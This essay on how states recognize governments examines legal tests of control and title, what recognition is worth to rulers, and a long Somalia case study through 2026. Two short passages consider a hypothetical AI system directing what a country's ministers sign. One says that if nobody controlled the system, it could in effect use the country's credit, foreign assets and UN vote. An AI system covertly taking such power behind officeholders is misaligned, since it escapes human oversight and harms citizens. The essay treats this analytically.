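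The emir's democratic title was weak. In 1986 he had dissolved parliament, suspended parts of the constitution and begun ruling by decree. After the Western press criticized his record, his government invited more than 1,000 Kuwaitis, including opposition leaders, to a congress in Jeddah in October 1990. According to *Who is a legitimate government in exile?*, the opposition affirmed its loyalty and reportedly received a promise that the 1962 constitution would return. The exiled government evidently thought it needed to look representative even though its opponent was a foreign army.

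Soldiers in Haiti overthrew Jean-Bertrand Aristide, the elected president, in September 1991 and took control of Port-au-Prince. Aristide went into exile, but his government kept the UN seat. The General Assembly supported him in resolutions in 1991, 1992 and 1993, but the military stayed in power. In 1994 the Security Council authorized the use of force. American troops landed that September, after the coup leaders had agreed to step down, and Aristide returned in October.

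Sierra Leone's president, Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, had also won an election. Soldiers deposed him in May 1997 and held Freetown while he lived in neighbouring Guinea. His government remained the recognized one and kept the seat. Nigerian-led West African troops drove the junta from the capital in February 1998, and Kabbah returned in March. Robin Cook, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that Britain had "continued to recognize" Kabbah throughout, although Britain had officially stopped recognizing governments in 1980.

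Each lawyer's theory fits some of these cases better than others. Supporters of the control test could say that the occupation of Kuwait and the junta in Sierra Leone both ended within ten months, too soon for their control to count as consolidated. Haiti is harder to explain this way because its military rulers held the country for three years, longer than Tinoco had held Costa Rica.

Talmon can easily explain the continued recognition of Kuwait's government, because Iraq's invasion clearly breached international law. He thought continuing to recognize Aristide and Kabbah was in principle unlawful, since both had lost power in internal coups. Pavlopoulos sees Aristide's case in Haiti as strong evidence for his constitutional rule, and Kabbah's case also fits it. He explains Kuwait by the presumption that regimes installed by invaders are not autonomous.

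In all three cases, the exiled government returned because foreign troops had defeated its rivals or made them leave. Recognition had preserved its legal claim but was not enough to restore it to power. Talmon notes that a recognized government in exile can still dispose of the state's assets abroad, represent the state in court and consent to foreign military intervention. Other countries can therefore choose whom to recognize and then rely on that government's invitation when they send troops.

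### Objections to both tests

The control test gives an advantage to whoever has more soldiers. Tinoco's position as secretary of war helped him seize power, and once he had governed long enough, his acts could bind the country. Requiring that control be consolidated delays the reward for a coup but does not remove it, because someone planning one knows that other states will object at first and recognize him later if he holds on.

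The control test also cannot by itself explain recognized governments in exile, which by definition do not control their countries. Lauterpacht's preference for incumbents explains why a government may keep its status while the fighting is undecided, but not why states kept recognizing Aristide's government for three years after he had clearly lost power. Even Talmon, who starts from effective control, had to add representation and illegality to account for what states did.

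Supporters of title avoid these problems, but they need someone to judge who has it. In Ivory Coast, the UN secretary-general's special representative certified the election result, which gave other governments a common answer. Usually no such procedure exists. Pavlopoulos's own examples show how uncertain the answer can be:

- In Honduras in 2009, the army expelled President Manuel Zelaya, and parliament accepted a resignation letter that may not have been genuine. The text of the constitution did not clearly forbid what had happened, but other states agreed that Zelaya was still president.
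- In Ukraine in 2014, parliament replaced President Viktor Yanukovych without meeting the constitution's conditions for impeachment. Britain and Lithuania accepted the new government, while Russia said that the lawful president had been overthrown.
- In Venezuela from 2019, both Nicolás Maduro and Juan Guaidó claimed the presidency under the same constitution. The supreme court had ruled against the National Assembly that backed Guaidó, but there was also a rival supreme court in exile.

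In Venezuela, each foreign government could choose the reading of the constitution that suited its policy and present it as law. Researchers for the German parliament warned that recognizing a president on the basis of a disputed reading was hard to reconcile with the rule against interference. Pavlopoulos accepts that lawful title is unclear in some cases but does not think this makes it worthless as a test, since any legal standard can be difficult to apply. That is a fair reply for a court, which must reach a decision and can hear both sides, but it is less convincing for foreign ministries, which act separately and often have an interest in the outcome.

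A government recognized for its lawful title can also keep that recognition for years while able to do little. Yemen's president, Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi, retracted his resignation in February 2015, after rebels had taken the capital. Almost all states continued to accept him as president until he handed over his powers in April 2022. Poland's wartime government in London lost British and American recognition in July 1945, but some states still recognized it in the 1950s, and the Vatican did so until 1958, when it had been outside Poland for nearly two decades.

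These delays cause practical problems. Foreigners who need a visa, a trade permit or the release of a prisoner have to deal with whoever controls the territory, while the recognized government holds the seat and perhaps the bank accounts. Citizens may live under one authority while another signs treaties in their name. Supporters of lawful title can answer that recognizing whoever holds the territory would encourage more coups and invasions. Which danger is greater depends partly on how often refusing to recognize the new rulers restores the ousted government. In the three cases above, restoring it also took foreign troops.

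### Rivals that outsiders can see

These lawyers disagreed, but they were all asking which of two rival groups other states should accept as a country's government. Tinoco and the restored government each had a constitution, and Aristide and the generals both claimed to speak for Haiti. Outsiders could identify the rivals and find out who held the capital.

Pavlopoulos explicitly assumes that a government is a person or group that claims to be the government. An official already in office can maintain that claim simply by not resigning.

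None of these writers considered AI, so their tests apply only by inference to a government whose ministers merely sign what AI systems decide. The ministers would still hold their posts under the constitution, officials would still obey their orders, and the AI systems would presumably not claim to be the government. On the usual reading, the ministers would therefore pass both tests.

Pavlopoulos describes effective control as the effective direction of the exercise of public authority, so a lawyer could argue that ministers who approve everything put in front of them lack it. But under Pavlopoulos's rule, a constitutional government does not need effective control to keep its status. Lauterpacht's test would not settle the matter either, since it covers when other states should transfer recognition to a new government, and here no other group would be seeking it.

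## The view that recognition lasts because it is useful

Some writers, most of them political scientists, ask who benefits from recognition, while lawyers who argue over control and title try to settle whom other states ought to recognize. These political scientists and like-minded writers argue that a government that has lost control holds on to its recognized status because it can still borrow, sell and sign agreements in the country's name, and that other governments continue to recognize it because they need someone to deal with.

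### What a recognized government can do

The philosopher Thomas Pogge compares seizing a country with robbing a warehouse. Thieves who overpower the guards can sell the goods, but the buyer does not lawfully own them. When a group overpowers an elected government and sells the country's oil, however, the buyer becomes the lawful owner, and the courts and police of every other state will protect the purchase. Pogge (2007), in *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right*, calls this power to transfer ownership the "resource privilege".

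Pogge's main example was Nigeria, which exported about two million barrels of oil a day, worth $50 million to $100 million. Whoever held power could spend the money on weapons and soldiers, which kept him in power and kept the money coming in. By Pogge's count, military strongmen had ruled Nigeria for 28 of the previous 36 years. He thought even an honest elected president could not spend the oil revenue solely on the public, because officers who lost their share could quickly take it back.

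Pogge also describes a "borrowing privilege", which lets a ruler take out loans that the country must repay, even after he has left power. Lenders will therefore lend more, and at lower interest, than they would to the ruler personally. A later government that refuses to pay loses its own access to credit, so refusals are rare, even when the previous ruler stole the money. In 2003, debt payments were 10.1 percent of Angola's national product and 2.6 percent of Congo's. Rulers can also sign treaties that bind future citizens and spend state funds on the arms they need to stay in office.

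Pogge argues that rich countries share moral responsibility for bad government in poor ones, because they uphold rules that reward people for seizing power. He cites two Yale economists who found that democracies were less likely to survive in countries with large resource sectors, and he argues that this effect depends on letting any ruler sell the resources. Among other remedies, he proposed that new democracies declare in their constitutions that only a constitutional, democratic government could validly sell public property. Buyers would then, in effect, have to check whether a government had the legal right to sell.

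In his account, other states recognize whichever group controls most of the means of coercion, so he does not explain why they would recognize a government that has lost them. But the privileges are legal powers, so a recognized government seems to keep them in law even after it loses control in practice. Some remain more useful than others. A government that has lost its oilfields cannot deliver oil, and it can borrow only if lenders expect the country to repay them one day. But it can still sign a treaty as long as other states accept its minister's signature.

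A recognized government can also invite foreign troops with little more than a signature, and this power may be worth more than any loan, as Mobutu's calls for help in Shaba suggest. It can claim state assets abroad, even from exile, because a bank holding a country's reserves needs to know whose instructions to follow.

Some other powers survive the loss of territory. Each UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, however little of the country its government controls. An embassy can issue passports as long as border officials elsewhere accept them. Its diplomats have immunity, which a review of political scientist Stephen Krasner's book *Sovereignty* traces to the legal equality of states.

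Aid is the largest regular benefit of recognition for many poor countries. According to Englebert's *Africa* (2009), about half of African states received at least 10 percent of their national product in aid, and eleven received more than 20 percent. Even Ghana and Uganda, which were doing relatively well, depended on aid for more than half of their budgets. Donors can send food and medicine through charities, but they need a government to sign for a loan or a grant to the treasury.

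### Who gains inside the country

The political scientist Christopher Clapham used the phrase "letterbox sovereignty" for the habit of treating whoever opens the letters sent to the presidential palace as the country's ruler, regardless of how far from the palace that person's orders carry. In *Africa and the International System*, he argues that African rulers often strengthened their own hold at home by using conventions meant to protect states.

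William Reno, another political scientist, studied rulers who governed with hardly any working institutions. Reno (1995) borrowed an image from the sociologist Emmanuel Terray, who contrasted the Africa of the air-conditioner, with its ministers, parliaments and laws, with the Africa of the veranda, where people actually exercised power. A ruler needed the Africa of the air-conditioner mainly to obtain resources from abroad. A capable ministry or army could threaten him because, according to GSDRC's summary of Reno's work, strong men used the bureaucracy to build rival centres of power. Kolstø reports that Reno thought such leaders had, in extreme cases, an incentive to destroy the remaining institutions. Rulers who provided no postal service would still "jealously guard the unfulfilled prerogatives of state sovereignty".

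Reno also explained why regional strongmen stayed loyal to governments that could not control them. Foreign firms preferred to deal with a sovereign state, so a strongman who kept his connection to the capital could do private business under the state's legal cover. Kolstø notes that contracts made in an unrecognized territory, by contrast, may not be binding internationally, and that investors there risk losing access to the larger market of the state that the territory left.

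Charles Taylor's rebellion in Liberia shows how much a rebel leader could do without international recognition. Taylor declared himself president in July 1990, but other states did not recognize him as such. West African troops then pushed his forces out of the capital, Monrovia, and protected an interim government there under Amos Sawyer. According to *Capital Cities in Civil Wars* (Landau-Wells 2008), Taylor went on to control up to 90 percent of the country. He set up ministries, enforced a single currency, received representatives of foreign governments and dealt extensively with foreign companies.

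Taylor's business deals suggest that the advantage of recognition can be small, at least for someone who controls territory with valuable resources. Clapham likewise wrote, in the chapter *The privatisation of diplomacy*, that African insurgents were gaining access to the outside world on terms close to those of recognized governments. Yet Taylor attacked Monrovia again in 1992 and 1996, and then won the 1997 presidential election. He evidently thought the recognized office was worth having even after obtaining much of what it offered, though he may have wanted the capital for other reasons as well.

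Pierre Englebert thought that Reno's argument explained why warlords with minerals to sell stayed within the state, but not why leaders in poor, peaceful regions did too. He also thought that Jackson and Rosberg had shown how recognition helped African states withstand challenges, but not why there were so few challenges. Judging by patterns in other parts of the world, he estimated that Africa should have had two to five times as much secessionist conflict as it did.

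Englebert's explanation is "legal command", the power to order people about by making laws and other enforceable rules. A bankrupt government cannot pay its supporters, but it can appoint them to office. A governor, police officer or court clerk can then use the post to extract money from people nearby, and go-betweens earn a living by helping citizens deal with arbitrary officials. Englebert argues that legal command survives when the government can no longer do anything else, because it comes from recognition by other states. A local leader who seceded would normally lose it and be left with an unrecognized state that had nothing comparable to hand out. Many leaders of neglected regions therefore compete for posts in the existing state, even if it has used violence against them.

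Some do secede, or try to. *Compliance and defiance to national integration in Barotseland and Casamance* (Englebert 2005) contrasts the Lozi leaders of western Zambia, who chose not to challenge the state, with the many Diola elites in southern Senegal who did. *Let's stick together*, by Englebert and Hummel, attributes most African secessions to differences in the relative rewards of sovereignty. That could be right, but researchers would have to measure the rewards before a rebellion starts, because it is easy to conclude afterwards that the rebels must have had little to lose.

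Englebert probably also overstates how well legal command survives the collapse of a government. A clerk can charge for a stamp only while people expect somebody to check the document. Where militias run the checkpoints, an appointment signed in the capital may be worth very little. His argument fits countries such as Congo, where officials still turned up for work, better than countries whose administration had vanished.

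### What other governments gain

If recognition mainly benefits rulers and their local allies, other governments need a reason to keep granting it. Krasner starts from the observation that people use "sovereignty" for several different things. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, distinguishes four:

- Interdependence sovereignty is a state's ability to control what crosses its borders.
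- Domestic sovereignty covers the structures of authority inside a state and their ability to regulate behaviour there.
- Vattelian sovereignty, named after the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's internal affairs. Krasner earlier called it "Westphalian".
- International legal sovereignty is mutual recognition between states.

A country can have some of these without the others. In the 1990s, Zaire had recognition without effective authority at home. The eastern European states had recognition during the Cold War, although the Soviet Union had deeply penetrated their political structures. Members of the European Union have used their right to make treaties to give up some of their autonomy, for example to the European Court of Justice, but other countries still recognize them.

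Governments still say that these attributes belong together, but they often act as if they did not. Krasner calls this "organized hypocrisy". Leaders endorse principles that conflict, such as human rights and non-intervention, and no higher authority can make them honour either one. When a principle conflicts with their interests, they usually follow their interests. Krasner thinks the principles still matter, because they give governments a familiar script for coordinating with each other and justifying what they do.

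In *Recognition*, Krasner (2013) applied this view to decolonization. By the end of the 1950s, most colonial powers had found that ruling their colonies cost more than it brought in, but they still had interests there and needed a local government that could make agreements. They recognized the new states without asking whether these met the usual conditions, because any alternative to sovereign statehood would have been too expensive. Krasner thinks other states recognized weak successors to the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia for similar reasons.

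A recognized government gives outsiders a single party to deal with in a country. Creditors know whom to bill, donors know who can accept a grant, and a foreign power that wants to send troops knows whose permission to seek. Without such a government, they might have to bargain with several armed groups, none of which could bind the others or the country's future rulers.

This need gives weak rulers some leverage. In a later essay, Reno describes policy-makers' dilemma over whether to prop up rulers who present themselves as bulwarks against disorder. These rulers have protected themselves by dividing their potential opponents, which has helped create the conditions for a long war if they fall. Worse government may therefore make their removal look more frightening from abroad.

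### Recognition that brings little gain

France had interests to protect in its former colonies. Most countries have no loans to collect from any particular weak state and no plans to send it aid or troops, yet they still recognize it. A theory based on usefulness also has to explain why they do.

Supporters of the theory can reply that these countries also have little to gain by stopping. Continuing recognition requires almost nothing of a distant government, whereas withdrawing it would take effort, cause offence and perhaps set an awkward precedent. This is plausible and fits Krasner's point that changing the system would be burdensome. But the argument holds only because recognition continues unless somebody acts to end it. That default comes from the presumption of continuity and from the agreement on borders that Jackson and Rosberg described, so usefulness cannot replace these older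 explanations.

Governments can also get the practical benefits of recognition without granting it. When the United States switched its recognition to Beijing in 1979, it wanted to keep essentially normal relations with Taiwan. Congress passed a law under which Taiwan would be treated like any other state, and the American Institute in Taiwan became an embassy in all but name. Kosovo manages even though, by Krasner's count, 102 UN members do not recognize it. Brookings' *The mystery of phantom states* cites the durability of unrecognized states as evidence that formal sovereignty has lost some of its value. A government can therefore deal with whoever is in charge and leave the question of status open.

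However, Taiwan and Kosovo have rich supporters and working institutions. Recognition may be the main protection for a government with neither, and Krasner observes that no recognized state has been conquered in the contemporary world. Recognition also matters most to the people who hold office because of it, so its usefulness explains why they try to keep it better than it explains why distant countries grant it.

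This view is less helpful in explaining which claimant other governments choose to recognize. Landau-Wells examined four civil wars and found that control of the capital was necessary for recognition in all of them, while political expediency explained less. Her findings are compatible with Krasner's account, since governments may find it convenient to deal with whoever holds the capital. But he expects leaders to follow a rule when it suits them and break it when it does not, so almost any decision fits his account unless someone specifies their interests in advance.

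### Directing a government that others recognize

The powers that come with recognition belong to an office. A minister's signature binds the country whether he made the decision himself, took a bribe or followed orders, except in the unusual case where a court later sets the agreement aside. Recognition is therefore valuable to anyone who can direct the officeholders.

Foreign companies understood long ago that an official could have the legal power to sell a country's resources without being an effective ruler. Pogge points out that until 1999 most rich countries allowed their firms to bribe foreign officials and even to deduct the bribes from their taxable income. A company that bribed a minister to sell it a mine was paying for his legal power to transfer ownership.

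Foreign governments have directed recognized states more openly. In the nineteenth century, committees of foreign bondholders regulated financial activities in some Balkan countries that had borrowed abroad. After Soviet-led forces ended the Prague Spring in 1968, Czechoslovakia remained a recognized state, but Krasner writes that outsiders imposed the institutions and personnel that dictated its policies. The Soviet Union could have annexed the country, but it would then have lost a separate state that could sign treaties and vote at the UN.

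None of these writers discussed AI, but one can infer from their work that if an AI system actually decided what a country's ministers signed, whoever controlled the system could use the country's credit, foreign assets and vote. If nobody controlled it, the system itself could in effect use them. Either way, there would be a strong reason to leave the ministers in office, because removing them would force other states to decide whether to recognize whatever replaced them.

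## What happened to Somalia's recognition after its government collapsed

Rebels drove President Siad Barre out of Mogadishu, Somalia's capital, in January 1991, and then could not agree on who should replace him. For almost ten years Somalia had no generally recognized government. Since 2000 it has always had one, but none has controlled the whole country. Somalia remained a member of the UN throughout, so its history offers evidence on how a state survives without a government and, after 2000, on how a government survives without full control.

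| Period | Who controlled the country | Who acted for Somalia at the UN | Recognized government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2000 | Rival factions and local authorities | Diplomats with no effective government behind them, at least through 1992 | None generally, though several states recognized Ali Mahdi Muhammad |
| 2000–2004 | Mostly factions; the government held little of Mogadishu | Transitional National Government | Transitional National Government, though not everywhere |
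| 2004–2012 | Factions, Islamist movements, and Ethiopian and African Union troops | Transitional Federal Government | Transitional Federal Government, though not formally by the United States |
| Since 2012 | The government in Mogadishu and some other towns, regional governments, and the Islamist group al-Shabaab | Federal Government | Federal Government |

### Who acted for Somalia in 1991 and 1992

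In March 1992 Mr Justice Hobhouse, a judge in England's Queen's Bench Division, had to decide whether Somalia had a government. In *Republic of Somalia v. Woodhouse Drake & Carey (Suisse) S.A.* (1992), he described a country divided among armed movements, most of which drew on a single clan. Barre's followers still held part of the south. The United Somali Congress, which had taken Mogadishu, had split into two factions, one led by Ali Mahdi Muhammad and the other by General Mohamed Farah Aidid, and neither could take control of the city.

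Ali Mahdi had more support abroad. In July 1991 the president of Djibouti chaired a conference of six Somali groups, and the United States, the Soviet Union, China and many other countries sent representatives. The participants readopted Somalia's 1960 constitution for up to two years and named Ali Mahdi provisional president. Several states then recognized his government. But Aidid apparently stayed away from the conference, and heavy fighting broke out in Mogadishu that November. Ali Mahdi's prime minister, Omer Arteh Qalib, worked from a hotel in Riyadh.

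Somalia still had diplomats at the UN. In October 1991 it was among the sponsors of a draft General Assembly resolution about the island of Mayotte, which Kenya later submitted in a court case (Republic of Kenya, 2017). In January 1992 Somalia's chargé d'affaires (acting head of mission) forwarded a letter in which Qalib asked the Security Council to consider the situation in his country.

The Council met three days later. According to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand and Thirty-Ninth Meeting* (1992), its president proposed inviting the Somali representative to the table. Nobody objected or asked which government had appointed her. All 15 members then voted for a resolution.

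The UN Security Council's *Resolution 733* (1992) begins with "Considering the request by Somalia". This wording attributed the request to the country, so the members could act on it without deciding whether Qalib belonged to its government. The Secretary-General apparently went further, addressing Ali Mahdi as interim president when he sent him the text.

The Permanent Mission of Somalia to the United Nations was still working at the end of 1992, when it sent the Council its *Letter dated 23 December 1992 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (1992). Diplomats therefore still used Somalia's seat, at least in the first two years after the collapse, but they did not answer to anyone who governed the country.

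### How the Security Council dealt with consent

The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on Somalia in resolution 733 and asked the Secretary-General to seek a ceasefire. It used Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to act without a government's consent when it finds a threat to international peace. It did not use Chapter VII for the small peacekeeping force it created in April 1992. Peacekeepers normally operate with the host government's consent, and Somalia had no government to give it.

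The UN sought consent from local commanders instead of a national government. In a letter of November 1992, which the German monthly Blätter printed in translation, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali explained that UN troops operated only with the agreement of the "de facto authorities" in each area. Several of these authorities, Aidid in particular, had refused to let the troops into places that needed help. Boutros-Ghali concluded that peacekeeping could no longer work. He also told the Security Council that Somalia had no government able to request or permit the use of force.

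On 3 December 1992 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 794, which authorized an American-led force to use "all necessary means" to make aid delivery safe. The resolution mentions "urgent calls from Somalia" for help, so the members still treated the country as able to request it. But they based the operation on Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which doesn't require a state's consent. They also stressed that the situation was unique, which made it harder to cite as a precedent for sending troops elsewhere without consent.

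The Council thus treated Somalia as an existing state that nobody was governing. A stricter legal theory, such as the jurist Krystyna Marek's, might have led to a different result. As Hendrix (2006) explains in *Law Without State*, Marek held that a state exists only while an independent legal order is effective throughout its territory, so a sufficiently complete internal breakdown extinguishes it. Hendrix thought the usual rules on succession were of little help in Somalia's case, because lawyers had assumed that one government would follow another almost immediately.

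Somalia went without a government for most of a decade, but other governments did not conclude that it had ceased to exist. Carter (2000), in *International Law and State Failure*, compares Somalia with Yugoslavia and finds a "strong inertia" against declaring that a state has failed. He argues that governments overcome this inertia only when the declaration comes with a possible solution. Yugoslavia's republics could replace it as new states, but declaring Somalia extinct would have left most of its people without a state.

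Somalia shows that a state can survive nearly ten years without a government, which partly answers the question left open by the presumption of continuity. No one set a time limit that Somalia came close to reaching. The case is weaker evidence that other governments felt legally bound to preserve Somalia, since they had no attractive alternative.

### The cargo of rice

Hobhouse had to decide who could collect money that belonged to Somalia. The Somali state had bought a shipload of rice in January 1991, as Barre's government was falling, but the ship could not unload at Mogadishu because of the fighting. According to *"Mary" Aleko Maritime Co. Ltd. v Woodhouse Drake & Carey Suisse S.A.* (1991), a case summary by the London barristers' chambers 7KBW, the Somali Ministry of Defence was originally to receive the cargo. Somalia's "purported head representative" at the UN sent the ship to West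 Africa instead, and other Somalis objected. In March 1991, as the ship neared Abidjan in Ivory Coast, an English court dealt with an application to sell the rice. The rice sold for about $2.35 million, which went into the court's account.

Nobody disputed that the money was Somalia's. Qalib, writing from Riyadh, instructed London solicitors to collect it for the interim government, which said it needed the money to fight famine. In February 1992, after a hearing of about 20 minutes, another judge ordered the court to pay the solicitors $2 million unless someone gave a good reason not to.

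Fatuma Isaak Bihi, whom Barre's government had appointed as an ambassador to the UN, objected. She argued that Somalia had no government and that the money should stay where it was until the country had one. Hobhouse would not let her join the case as Somalia's representative because, by her own account, no government existed to authorize her. But he agreed to examine her argument, and the Attorney-General appointed a neutral lawyer to help him.

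English judges used to ask the Foreign Office which government Britain recognized, and follow the answer. Since Britain had stopped recognizing governments in 1980, Hobhouse had to decide for himself. He treated the Foreign Office's letters as evidence rather than instructions. In August 1991 its officials had written that it was "very difficult to judge" who the government was. By February 1992 they described formal contact with all the factions but government-to-government dealings with none.

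Hobhouse listed the factors that a court should consider:

- whether the claimant is the constitutional government of the state;
- how much administrative control it has over the territory, of what kind, and how stable this is;
- whether the British government deals with it, and in what way;
- in marginal cases, how widely other states recognize it as the government.

Ali Mahdi's government failed on the first three. The conference in Djibouti had no power under Somali law to choose Barre's successor, so he was not the constitutional president. He exercised virtually no administrative control, and Britain treated his government as one faction among several. Hobhouse did not think support from other states could make up for this. If they recognized an unconstitutional regime with almost no control, he wrote, they would be acting on policy, not law. He concluded that Somalia "currently has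 no government" and ordered the money to stay in court.

By then Somalia was the plaintiff, because the court had substituted it for the shipowners. It could own $2.35 million and be a party to a lawsuit, but nobody could spend the money on its behalf. Recognition of a state is therefore of limited use on its own, because most of the practical advantages that Pogge and Englebert describe depend on an officeholder whose signature others will accept.

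Hobhouse also wrote that a constitutional government that loses control "may not immediately" lose its status, whereas an insurgent group has to establish control before it can become a government. On this reasoning, Kabbah's government in Sierra Leone could keep its status when soldiers expelled it in 1997, but Ali Mahdi's had never acquired that status. Hobhouse did not say how long a government keeps its status after losing control.

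The ruling covers only who may act for a state in an English court. It has remained influential there, and ICLR, which publishes the official English law reports, lists a 2002 House of Lords decision that approved a passage from it. But foreign ministries can take a different view, as some had in 1991. Over the next decade, they and the UN accepted Somali governments that might well have failed Hobhouse's test.

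### Local order without a state

In *Governance without Government in Somalia* (2006/07), the political scientist Ken Menkhaus found that Somali communities without a government had built their own arrangements for keeping security and settling disputes. They relied on clan elders, Islamic courts, local administrations and businesspeople who needed safe markets and roads. These arrangements were fragile and varied greatly from place to place, but they gave many Somalis some protection from violence and theft.

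In Menkhaus's account, people's interests changed as they acquired property. Merchants in Mogadishu who had once done business with warlords stopped paying them in the late 1990s. They hired militiamen away from the warlords and put them under the authority of Islamic courts. The merchants wanted order, but not necessarily a central state, which might tax them or fall to a rival clan. Diplomats who tried to revive the state often overlooked the local systems that already worked.

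Hendrix describes business under these conditions. In 2004 Coca-Cola signed a franchise agreement with a Somali company that had almost 400 shareholders from all of the country's clans. Radio and television stations operated in Mogadishu even though neither its airport nor its seaport was usable. Somalis could take disputes to a clan or Islamic court, but foreign companies had no national court to enforce a judgment against a Somali business. Somalis had just as much difficulty enforcing their rights against foreigners.

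This evidence suggests that "collapse" is an imprecise word for what happened. Jackson and Rosberg defined control as rule by a single government across a territory, and by that definition no one controlled Somalia. But local authorities still did a great deal of governing. Other states would not recognize them as Somalia's government, and most did not seek that recognition. None of them could sign a treaty, borrow from the IMF or issue a passport that foreign border officials had to accept. Somalia had some local order but no government that other states could deal with, which helps explain why outsiders put so much effort into creating one.

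### Governments that began with recognition

Outsiders and Somalis repeatedly tried to create a new government. Hendrix cites a count of 13 failed attempts before 2004. In Addis Ababa in 1993, the factions agreed to set up a national council as the "repository" of Somali sovereignty, but the council never operated. The UN withdrew its troops in 1995 without having restored a government.

The attempt in 2000 was more successful abroad. Delegates from Somalia's clans met in Arta, Djibouti, formed a national assembly and chose Abdiqasim Salad Hassan as president of a Transitional National Government. According to the United Nations' *Somalia's President Describes First Step in New Era of Peace, Stability* (2000), he spoke to the General Assembly as president of Somalia on 15 September, weeks after taking office. He called the new national assembly the first step towards restoring central authority.

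The new government's leader had hardly any authority at first. *Government recognition in Somalia and regional political stability* (2002) found that fighting between clans and faction leaders still divided southern Somalia a year later. But the government had taken back Somalia's seats at the UN and in all the relevant regional organizations. Somaliland, the north-western region that had declared independence in 1991, had a fairly stable administration but no international recognition.

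According to the 2002 study, the contrast arose because other governments use recognition to influence political reality, not merely to acknowledge it, and their specific interests determine who gets it. This complicated efforts to make peace in Somalia. For example, Djibouti had hosted the conference and supported the new government, while Ethiopia backed faction leaders who opposed it.

This fits the case better than either of the lawyers' tests. Abdiqasim lacked control and had no obvious title under an earlier Somali constitution. By Hobhouse's factors, his government looked much like Ali Mahdi's, since both came out of conferences in Djibouti and neither could govern. The wide range of clans at Arta may have made his claim more convincing, but other states very likely recognized him in the hope that he would become effective.

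Like Krasner's account, this explanation is easy to fit to a decision afterwards. It would be stronger if it could predict that Ali Mahdi would gain only some acceptance in 1991 and that Abdiqasim would gain wide acceptance in 2000.

If other states hoped to make the government effective, they failed. Somalia's Transitional National Government spoke for the country again at the General Assembly in September 2002, but it never extended its power much beyond parts of Mogadishu. In 2004 another conference, in Kenya, replaced it with the Transitional Federal Government. Hendrix points out how odd it was that a government that had never taken power had brought Somalia into the African Union, and that its successor was now asking the African Union to help put it into power.

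### What a government without control could sign

The Transitional Federal Government spent its first months in Nairobi because Mogadishu was too dangerous. It had moved to the town of Baidoa by June 2006, when an alliance of Islamic courts captured Mogadishu. Ethiopian troops drove the courts out that December, citing an invitation from the recognized government. African Union soldiers arrived in 2007 to protect the government. Al-Shabaab, which had grown out of the courts' militia, then took most of the south, and by 2010 the government held only a few districts of Mogadishu.

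In June 2008, the Security Council responded to piracy by adopting resolution 1816, which allowed foreign navies into Somali waters. The permission covered only states cooperating with the Transitional Federal Government, and the Council recorded that this government had consented in a letter from Somalia's ambassador. In 1992, Boutros-Ghali had said that nobody could give such consent. Conditions in southern Somalia were not obviously better in 2008, but the country now had a recognized government that could give it.

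In April 2009 a minister in Somalia's transitional government signed a memorandum with Kenya about the two countries' overlapping claims to the seabed. The transitional parliament rejected it a few months later. When the countries went to the International Court of Justice, the judges held in 2017 that the memorandum was a valid treaty and had bound Somalia since the minister signed it, and they did so without asking how much of the country his government controlled.

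Kenya also argued that Somalia had accepted Kenya's version of the sea boundary by not protesting for many years, and it presumably cited Somali activity at the UN in 1991 to show that Somalia could have spoken up. The judges rejected the argument in 2021, noting that civil war had left Somalia without a fully operational government between 1991 and 2005, which included all the years when the Transitional National Government held the UN seat. International law thus protected Somalia from some consequences of its government's weakness, but still bound it to a promise that a weak government had made.

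Other states knew that these governments did not control the country but kept recognizing them. Diplomats negotiated with them in foreign hotels, and foreign soldiers guarded their offices.

### Wider recognition after 2012

The transitional period ended in 2012, when Somali leaders adopted a provisional constitution and a new parliament elected Hassan Sheikh Mohamud president of the Federal Government of Somalia. In January 2013 the United States recognized a Somali government for the first time since 1991. For several years before that, it had supplied the transitional government with money and weapons without formally recognizing it.

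The IMF followed in April 2013, recognizing the new government after a 22-year break in relations. It relied on the broad support other countries had given the government rather than making its own assessment of the government's control. Recognition allowed the IMF to send advisers, but Somalia could not borrow because it still owed the fund about $352 million from before the collapse. Recognition also made Mohamud's administration responsible for repaying that debt, years before it could obtain a new loan.

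The government held more territory by this time, which supports the lawyers who think control matters. Al-Shabaab had withdrawn from most of Mogadishu in August 2011, and African Union troops were retaking other towns. The wider recognition of 2013 may have been partly a response to these gains. But foreign soldiers had made many of the gains, and Hobhouse had asked what control a government exercised "of itself".

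On 6 June 2024 the General Assembly elected Somalia to the Security Council for 2025 and 2026. *Questions of Sovereignty* (Ibrahim and Majid, 2024) contrasts the election with the government's weak control at home. The government worked from a fortified zone in Mogadishu, regional governments gave it limited loyalty, and al-Shabaab arguably held more territory in the south than the government did. Al-Shabaab could also tax businesses in government-held areas. Many Somalis took their disputes to its courts, which they considered fairly just and which could enforce their judgments.

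Ibrahim and Majid think recognition has made this worse. They draw on work by Aisha Ahmad and her colleagues, who describe two political bargains in Somalia. One is between federal and regional leaders, and foreign governments support it in the name of Somali sovereignty. The other is between al-Shabaab and civilians living under its influence. Since federal leaders get their money and protection from abroad, they have less reason to provide services or negotiate with their rivals. Menkhaus, whom Ibrahim and Majid quote, called the federal arrangement "principally a division of spoils".

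It is plausible that recognition weakens the incentive to govern well, and Jackson and Rosberg made a similar complaint about Zaire. But a lack of recognition may not be enough to create that incentive. In the 1990s, no Somali faction leader had general recognition or the aid that came with it, and none of them built a national administration.

### A disputed president in 2026

Foreign support for Somalia has recently become less dependable. In December 2025 Israel recognized Somaliland as an independent state. According to The Standard's *Gulf rivalries intersect with Somalia's political crisis*, the United States suspended all assistance to the Somali government the following month after accusing officials of demolishing a World Food Programme warehouse and seizing food aid. Somali officials denied the accusation. The suspension did not affect Somalia's UN membership or its place on the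 Security Council, so a government can lose much of what makes recognition valuable while its legal position stays the same.

In the Heritage Institute's *Somalia's Juridical Sovereignty and the Perils of an Evolving Post–Rules-Based Order*, the Somali researcher Ibrahim Mukhtar argues that Somalia can no longer rely on its legal status alone, because powerful states are paying less attention to the rules that protected it. He adds that about 80 percent of Somalis were born after 1991 and have never lived in a united country. His warning is about the future. Israel broke with more than three decades of practice when it recognized Somaliland, but one recognition is little evidence that other states will follow.

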